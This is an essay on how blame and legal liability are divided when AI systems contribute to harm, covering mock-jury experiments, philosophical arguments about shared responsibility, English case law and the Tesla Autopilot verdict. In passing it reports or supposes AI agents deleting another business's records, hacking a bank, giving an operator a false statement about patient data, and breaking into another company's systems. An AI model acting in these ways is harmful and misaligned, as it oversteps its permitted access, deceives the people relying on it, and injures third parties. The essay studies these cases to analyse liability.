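People disagree about whether an AI can be blamed. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, surveyed 1,153 people in three studies and found that this view largely determined how much they blamed a system that had caused harm. Those who thought blaming machines made no sense did not blame it, while others blamed it as much as the people involved. Both groups blamed developers and users heavily. When the system gave a simple explanation of its decision, blame did not change unless the explanation revealed discrimination, in which case people blamed the developers and users more.

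A court cannot make an AI pay, so the blame that some jurors would give it has to go to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines who receives that blame. The researchers gave 199 American mock jurors two of four fictional civil cases each. After learning what counts as fault in law, the jurors divided 100 percent of it between the victim, the person who had used the AI, the company that had built and offered it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

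In the first round, 36 percent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case, most often when it had contributed directly to the loss. In one such case, which resembled the PocketOS incident, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted another shop's records from the server the two businesses shared. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37 percent of answers about that case, but in only about 10 percent of answers about a man who ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor before dieting.

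A few jurors gave explanations that bear on Andrew Ferguson's worry about companies describing their tools in human terms. One gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the records and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 percent but thought it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Jurors who saw more human qualities in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the cases.

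One juror's answers show how the second round worked. In this case, an author had emailed his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The company trained its AI on the upload, strangers obtained long passages from the novel, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Nguyen and colleagues used the comparisons in the last two columns to work out how the AI's 15 percent of the blame had been reassigned.

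| | Juror's first answer | Juror's answer without the AI | If the company took the AI's whole share | If all shares grew in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author (victim) | 10% | 25% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Editor (user) | 35% | 45% | 35% | 41.2% |
| Company | 40% | 30% | 55% | 47.1% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – | – |

The first comparison assumes that the company should answer for its own AI and take on the AI's full 15 percent of the blame. By that standard, the juror gave the author 15 points too many and the editor 10 too many, so 25 points went to the wrong people. This total exceeds the AI's 15 points because the juror also took 10 points away from the company.

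The second comparison removes the AI and scales up the other shares proportionally to total 100, which requires no assumption about who should answer for the AI. The author's 10 percent becomes 11.8 percent (10 of the remaining 85 points). By this measure, the author received about 13 points too many and the editor about 4 too many, roughly 17 in total.

Another juror started with the same percentages and ended with 12 percent of the blame for the author, 41 for the editor and 47 for the company. That juror moved eight points to the author and editor by the first measure and none by the second, apart from rounding.

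The two measures also give very different overall results. By the first measure, 71 of the 97 answers that gave the AI some fault (73 percent) moved at least part of it to the victim or the user, compared with 26 of 95 (27 percent) by the second. In the 71 answers, the extra fault went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

The higher figure is right only if the company ought to take the AI's whole share, which is a moral and legal claim that no experiment can establish. The lower figure is better evidence that some jurors actively favoured the company once they could no longer blame the AI. It may still be too high, because people often change their answers when asked the same question twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included.

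At least one juror still blamed the company, writing that if a machine could not answer for what it did, "its creator should bear the burden". Jurors would also have less reason to blame the victim in the hospital case. All four victims in the experiment had been careless in some way, but a patient on a ward has no part in deciding which server stays on. If jurors had given the hospital's agent a share of the fault, they would have to move it to the operator, the hospital or the developer.

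### Why the results seem to conflict

Researchers disagree on whether people blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for their mistakes, even though they took the difficulty of the situation into account. This is consistent with the earlier result that people blame the machine less when both it and a human fail, because Franklin and colleagues compared a self-driving car with a human driver, and neither had a partner to share the blame.

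Findings also seem to conflict on whether using an AI raises or lowers a person's blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the system had been active than if it had been inactive. A warning system without AI had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. So an AI assistant seems to reduce a person's responsibility, whereas the AI teammate at the bank increased it.

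One experiment compared a driver who had an active AI with a driver who had no working assistant, while the other compared a bank employee who worked with an AI with one who had a human colleague. Suppose people would give an operator 90 points of responsibility if she worked alone, 65 if she worked with an AI and 50 if she worked with another person. The AI would lower her score by 25 points in the first comparison and raise it by 15 in the second, so the same judgments could produce both results. Removing the second operator from Uber's test cars could likewise have increased the blame on Vasquez, because it left only a machine to share it with her.

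Blame also depends on what people know about the cause. Carro and Lagnado told people that the AI had decided to hack the bank, and people blamed it heavily. The bank's audit did not identify who had made the mistake, so people had to guess, and perhaps they found it easier to imagine a human making a free but bad decision. An operator may therefore receive more of the blame by default if the agent's records are missing or nobody can interpret them.

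The answer format can also create differences in results. On the bank team's slider, every point not given to the AI went to the human. The mock jurors' percentages also had to add up to 100, but the jurors could assign some to a company. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so Brown's blame could rise without anyone else's falling. A score of 65 on the slider therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 65 on a separate scale, and neither measures how severely a person ought to be punished.

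Finally, the drone overseers judged themselves after doing a task, while most other participants judged strangers. In the bank scenario, too, people assigned less responsibility to themselves than to Jo. So a jury may disagree with an operator who sincerely feels she had no choice.

### Vignettes and online volunteers

Participants who read the vignette were told as fact that the AI had chosen to hack the bank, whereas a trial would have to establish this through evidence, including cross-examination of experts. Real jurors hear evidence for days, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a courtroom by teaching people the legal tests for fault, but their jurors still answered alone, and no real person's money depended on the result. The drone overseers carried out a task under time pressure, but they were beginners who knew that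 no drone would really crash.

Some of Carro and Lagnado's scenarios were also odd. In the versions where the AI gave Brown instructions, it wanted money for its own political campaign. Readers who found this absurd may have blamed Brown simply because he was the more believable character.

All four studies from 2026 recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so their samples were not random samples of the public. The mock jurors all lived in the United States and had university degrees, whereas a real jury would include people without degrees and people who would never join such a website. Of the 312 people who opened the mock jury survey, 94 did not finish it. The drone and mock jury researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not.

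The results may also become outdated quickly. The car experiments began before most people had used a chatbot. If people blame the human partly because they think an AI only follows instructions, they may blame her less as they get used to agents that work for hours on their own.

### Which excuses the experiments tested

The drone overseers with only one option had something like the excuse that Brink and Nelkin call a loss of situational control. They understood what was happening but had no way to act well. Nobody threatened them, so it was not duress. Their reduced sense of responsibility fits Brink and Nelkin's theory, but it is evidence of how people judge themselves, not of how a court would judge them.

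Participants were much less sympathetic to someone who followed instructions. Brown received 87 points for obeying the AI, about as many as for giving the order himself. Criminal law is similarly strict, because an instruction without a serious threat is no defence to an obvious crime. But Brown knew that he was robbing a bank. No version of his story covers an operator who approves a shutdown because the agent recommends it, and who may believe that she is doing her job properly.

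The cases with distracted drivers come closest to testing reduced capacity, and people did not excuse the drivers. None of the experiments varied whether an employer had caused the problem, for example by scheduling 300 approvals in one shift. None tested a threat by an AI or varied the length of a deadline. Every drone overseer had seven seconds, so we cannot tell from their answers whether more time would have made them feel more responsible.

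The most important gap in these experiments is deception. None varied whether the AI gave the human a false statement that she then relied on, although courts have dealt with this problem in hundreds of cases about invented citations. The drone experiment came close on the last flight, when the AI left people with options that it had not classed as unsafe but that still led to a crash. But false reassurance probably does not explain why people with one option felt less responsible, because the AI had also screened the options for people with two or four, and they felt as responsible as people with all six.

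One of the mock jury cases did involve deception, but by a human criminal. A scammer played a husband a fake recording of his wife's voice, and the husband paid a $100,000 ransom without calling her, though her phone was on all day. A fan had made several such recordings, only one of them with the AI system, and the police could not tell which one the scammer had used. On average, jurors gave the couple about a fifth of the fault. Like the lawyers who did not look up their cases, the husband could easily have checked. But he lost his own family's money, while the hospital operator's mistake injured someone else.

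A direct test could use variant B of the hospital example. Some participants would read that the agent's statement about patient data was true, and others that it was false. Within each group, some would read about an operator who had a list of wards beside the screen, and others about one who had only the agent's word. If people judge as the courts have judged lawyers, they should blame the operator who ignored the list much more than the one who had nothing to check the statement against. If they instead blame both equally for trusting a machine, an operator with a good legal excuse would have trouble persuading a jury to accept it.

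## Whether excusing one party moves blame to another

Excusing one party need not move moral blame or criminal guilt to another, although compensation does have to come from somebody. Participants in several of those experiments had to divide 100 points of blame, so any point they took from the human went to someone else. People often think about excuses in the same way. If the hospital operator in variant B had good reason to believe the agent's false statement, they may conclude that the blame she escapes must fall on the hospital or the developer.

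### Two people fully to blame

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy" to assume that every bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. In his view, a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much her action contributed to it, how freely she acted and what she could have foreseen. Other people may change those facts, for instance by drugging her, but their responsibility does not reduce hers.

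Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. Now suppose a second assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Both assassins are fully responsible, because the first has done the same thing as before and is no less responsible when someone else does it too.

In Kaiserman's next case, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is less responsible for the death than a lone killer would be, because his shot was only part of the cause. Excusing one assassin would still not make the other more responsible, even though they seem to be sharing responsibility like a pie. Suppose the second man reasonably believed that his gun held blanks. He has an excuse, but the first man's bullet did no more of the damage than before, so the first man's responsibility stays the same. It would also be the same if the second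 gun had gone off by itself on a shelf.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead score a person's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Someone on the winning side of a 5–4 vote scores 1, because the outcome already depends on her vote. In a 9–0 vote, four others would have to switch first, so each voter scores one-fifth. Kaiserman thinks this measure repeats the fallacy by treating people as less responsible because others agreed with them. But even these scores have no fixed total, since they add up to 5 for the five winners in the close vote and 1.8 for the nine voters in the unanimous one.

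Most joint failures resemble the case of the hardy victim. The hospital's server went offline only because the agent asked and the operator approved. Excusing the operator because of the agent's false statement doesn't change how the developer built and tested the agent. A developer that had ignored reports of similar false statements would be equally at fault whether or not the operator had carelessly ignored a list on her desk. If the developer and the hospital had both taken every reasonable precaution, excusing her would leave nobody to blame.

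Kaiserman applies the same reasoning to coercion. A villain sends a runaway trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, the villain's real target. Kaiserman concludes that the bystander is responsible for the death, though he may deserve praise for saving ten people. Some philosophers say that the bystander's responsibility passes to the villain. But the bystander would have faced the same choice, with the same reasons, if the trolley had run away by accident. Kaiserman holds him responsible in that case too, where there is nobody to whom his responsibility could pass.

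This argument is weaker when people divide up duties. Suppose the hospital tells the operator that a colleague will check every request for patient data. This shifts some of her duty to the colleague, and blame for a missed check shifts with it. Deciding that checking was not her job often means deciding that it was someone else's, so excusing her can also mean blaming the colleague.

I think this objection shows that one party's excuse is connected to another's blame, but not that the excuse transfers blame. Kaiserman separates responsibility from blame, and accepts that blame also depends on a person's duties. The hospital divided those duties before the accident, and may have done so badly. For example, it may have assumed that the developer's software checked for patient data while the developer assumed that the hospital's staff did. It may also have told two people to check, in which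 case both can be fully at fault for not doing so. An operator's excuse is therefore a good reason to investigate the other parties, but it does not prove that any of them did wrong.

### Answering for someone else

Criminal law sometimes holds one person liable for what another did. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

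The nurse and her son were innocent agents. Their innocence mattered because it meant no other guilty person had chosen to kill the baby. But the mother's guilt came from her own plan, not from their innocence. She would have been just as wicked if the nurse had recognised the laudanum and given it to the baby out of malice, and both women would have been guilty.

People who coerce others are liable on similar grounds. In *R v Bourne* (1952), a man had forced his wife to take part in a sexual offence. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting it, even assuming that duress would have excused her. An English statute of 1861 lets courts punish anyone who helps, encourages or "procures" a serious offence as if they had committed it. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abandoning this kind of liability.

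*R v Millward* (1994) is closer to the hospital example. Millward told an employee to tow a trailer on a main road, using a tractor with a poorly maintained hitch. The trailer came loose and killed someone in another car. The driver had trusted the equipment, and the jury acquitted him of causing death by reckless driving. It convicted Millward, who was at fault for sending the driver out with it, of procuring that offence, and the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction.

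Civil law also makes deceivers pay. In *Langridge v Levy* (1837), a gun seller who knew that a customer's sons would use the gun falsely told the customer that a well-known gunsmith had made it. The gun burst and injured one of the sons, who won damages although he had not bought it.

An employer's liability for its employees is unusual because it does not depend on the employer's own fault. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had instructed him in writing not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he had been doing his job, though badly. Similarly, a hospital could not avoid paying for an operator's negligence by showing that it had given its operators a strict written rule about checking requests.

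### When the deceiver is a machine

All of these doctrines ultimately place blame on a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that a court can convict or order to pay, and an AI system is not one. If an outsider had planted the false statement in the hospital's records, *Michael* would fit the case well, because the outsider's lie would have passed through an agent that could not be guilty, like the boy, and then deceived a careful operator, like the nurse. The outsider would be guilty of whatever he had intended. If the agent produced the false statement without any such plan behind it, nobody corresponds to the mother.

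The hospital or developer cannot take her place just because it is the nearest organisation. Innocent agency requires the person using the innocent agent to have the guilty mind for the offence, and neither organisation wanted to hurt a patient. Millward's conviction depended on his own part in putting unsafe equipment on the road.

Under the employer's rule, the hospital must pay for the operator's negligence even if the hospital itself was not at fault. If she reasonably relied on the agent, she was not negligent, and the hospital is not liable under this rule. Excusing her can therefore reduce what the hospital owes. The patient would then have to prove that the hospital was itself negligent, perhaps in how it chose or supervised the agent, or that the developer sold a defective product. AB 316 prevents a defendant in California from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but it does not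 make anyone liable.

Criminal law has the same difficulty with companies. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that an American company can be guilty of a crime an employee committed at work for the company's benefit, while English law generally requires a senior manager to have committed it. Both approaches require a human with a guilty mind.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, largely because they could not prove that the danger had been obvious to senior people in the company. Poor communication within the company helped the defence by making it hard to show that managers had heard about earlier sailings with open doors.

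Parliament addressed this in 2007 by creating the offence of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors no longer need to find one manager who is guilty of the whole crime. They must still show that the organisation grossly breached its duty of care and that the way senior managers ran it was a substantial part of that breach. If the hospital's patient had died, this offence would fit a decision to schedule 300 approvals per shift much better than an unforeseeable error by the agent.

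The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would go further and treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, and a single false statement about one server would hardly be a pattern. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that this approach ignores how good the company's safeguards were.

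Slabe instead proposes a new offence, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. A company that developed and deployed an AI system would be guilty if the system caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Fault still matters, though a careful developer with poor records might fail to prove that it had been careful. The hospital would probably be outside the offence, because it used the agent but did not develop it.

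### What happened in Key Largo

Tort law often requires shares of fault to total 100 percent. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how this works when a driver and a driver-assistance system both contribute to a death. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial.

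On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Florida with Autopilot on, which steered within the lane and controlled the speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

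McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He said he knew that watching the road was his job and that the car would not stop for signs, but that he believed it would stop for a parked car. He resembles the lawyers who trusted invented cases, because he could easily have avoided relying on that belief by watching the road.

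Tesla had reason to expect drivers like McGee. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted it. Tesla also stated in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but let drivers use it elsewhere.

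The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the trial that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone had caused it. The victims' own experts could not rule out that he would have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot.

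The verdict rested on defective design and inadequate warnings, although the victims had also sued for negligent misrepresentation. Tesla was therefore liable as the car's maker, not for deception, as the gun seller in *Langridge* was.

### How 33 percent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant and had reportedly already settled with the Benavides family. Florida's rules let jurors assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, and generally make each defendant pay only for its own percentage. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber, whereas a civil jury in a case like this has to consider both the driver and the company.

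Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the jury's figures for the victims' losses: $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The jury then added punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla's bill follows from these figures:

- Benavides Leon's parents: 33% of $59 million = $19.47 million
- Angulo: 33% of $70 million = $23.1 million
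- punitive damages, all against Tesla = $200 million
- total = $242.57 million

McGee's 67 percent share of the fault comes to $86.43 million. The victims cannot collect that money from Tesla, so if the driver cannot pay, dividing the fault protects the company at the victims' expense.

The punitive damages did not depend on Tesla's 33 percent share of the fault. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which Florida defines as a conscious disregard or indifference to other people's safety. The jury gave Tesla the smaller share of the fault but still thought it deserved a severe punishment.

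Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) treats these two findings as hard to reconcile. It stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, "primarily responsible" and argues that the punitive award has no legal basis. As an argument about blame, this is close to the pie fallacy. McGee's recklessness does not show that Tesla behaved well, just as a second assassin does not make the first less guilty.

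The foundation and Tesla have a better argument, which concerns Tesla's own conduct. Tesla says that Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court rejected such damages in 2025 on very similar evidence. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on how carefully McGee drove.

### Changing the driver's share

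If the jury had been more sympathetic to McGee and assigned him only 40 percent of the fault, Tesla's share would have been 60 percent, although Tesla had designed, sold and advertised the same car. The table also includes a version in which McGee blacked out without warning, so he was not at fault and Tesla was the only party left to blame. The last column applies a limit Tesla wants, which caps punitive damages at three times its reduced share of the compensation.

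| Driver's share of fault | Tesla's share of the $129 million | Total with $200 million in punitive damages | Total with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (the verdict) | $42.57 million | $242.57 million | $170.28 million |
| 40% (invented) | $77.4 million | $277.4 million | $277.4 million |
| 0% (invented) | $129 million | $329 million | $329 million |

The limit makes no difference in the invented cases, because three times Tesla's share is more than $200 million. In the real case, it would reduce punitive damages by about $72 million. Under Tesla's reading, assigning more fault to the driver reduces both the compensation Tesla owes and the maximum punitive damages a jury can award against it.

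The compensation triples between the first row and the last, although Tesla's conduct is the same. This makes sense for compensation, because somebody has to bear the whole loss, but it would be a strange way to measure blame. Kaiserman distinguishes a person's responsibility from what she may have to pay. Jurors also cannot leave a share with the AI system, and mock jurors who had to reassign the AI's share often gave part of it to a victim or user.

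The same arithmetic could give the hospital and the developer opposite interests in whether the operator is excused. Suppose the patient's loss is $2 million, and a jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the operator, 20 percent to the hospital and 50 percent to the developer. The hospital pays its employee's share as well as its own, so it and the developer owe $1 million each. If the jury clears the operator and the other shares grow in proportion, the hospital owes about $570,000 and the developer about $1.43 million. The hospital then has a financial reason to defend her in court, even if its managers would prefer to blame her in public. But if jurors excused her because the hospital had exhausted her, they might assign her 30 percent to the hospital, which would still owe $1 million.

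The Benavides verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the limit on punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

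### Paying without settling blame

A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by making the developer or deployer pay whenever its AI system injures someone, either through strict liability or by treating the system like an employee. Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, whose owners pay for injuries no matter how careful they were.

This proposal is strongest for victims like Benavides Leon, who had no say in whether McGee used Autopilot. Under negligence law, they bear the cost of every accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. Suppose the hospital takes every precaution that is worth its cost, and one approval in 100,000 still causes a $2 million injury. The expected loss is $20 per approval. Patients bear that loss under a negligence rule, while under strict liability the hospital bears it and has to consider whether the agent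 is worth using at all. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

Strict liability would also spare the patient a long argument about what the agent's records mean. She would have to prove that the system caused her injury, but not that a particular engineer or manager should have prevented it. A company can insure against such claims or include their cost in its prices, which an injured patient cannot do.

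Businesses object that this would punish useful inventions. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the Tesla appeal, warns that liability for injuries caused by obvious human error would act as an "innovation tax". If manufacturers must pay whenever a reckless person misuses a safety feature, they may leave the feature out. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a system that prevents more injuries than it causes, because the developer pays for the injuries but does not collect the full value of the lives the system saves. It is less persuasive for an agent whose main benefit is reducing the hospital's staff costs.

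Even a perfect system of compensation would not establish whether the operator deserves punishment or dismissal. Slabe makes a similar point about companies, noting that damages move money between two parties but do not establish whether the conduct was wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. That may have suited both companies, but it did not determine whether anyone was at fault.

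An employee may have to repay the compensation that an employer provides to a victim. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer was liable to the father, and its insurers paid him. They then sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three votes to two, because the son had broken his duty to his employer to drive carefully. British insurers later agreed not to bring most such claims, but the case shows that an employer can pay for a wrong without relieving the employee of responsibility for it.

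The hospital would still have to decide whether to keep its operator. English employment law gives her some protection. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer that dismisses an employee for misconduct should genuinely believe the employee was guilty, and have reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. In variant B, the investigators would have to find out what the agent told her and whether she could have checked it. In variant D, they would have to ask why she had 300 requests to approve.

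Strict liability could make that investigation fairer in one respect, because the operator could give an honest account of her mistake without affecting the patient's compensation. But if the hospital has already paid, a court may never hear the evidence about her workload or the agent's false statement. The hospital would then judge her for an accident its own decisions helped cause.
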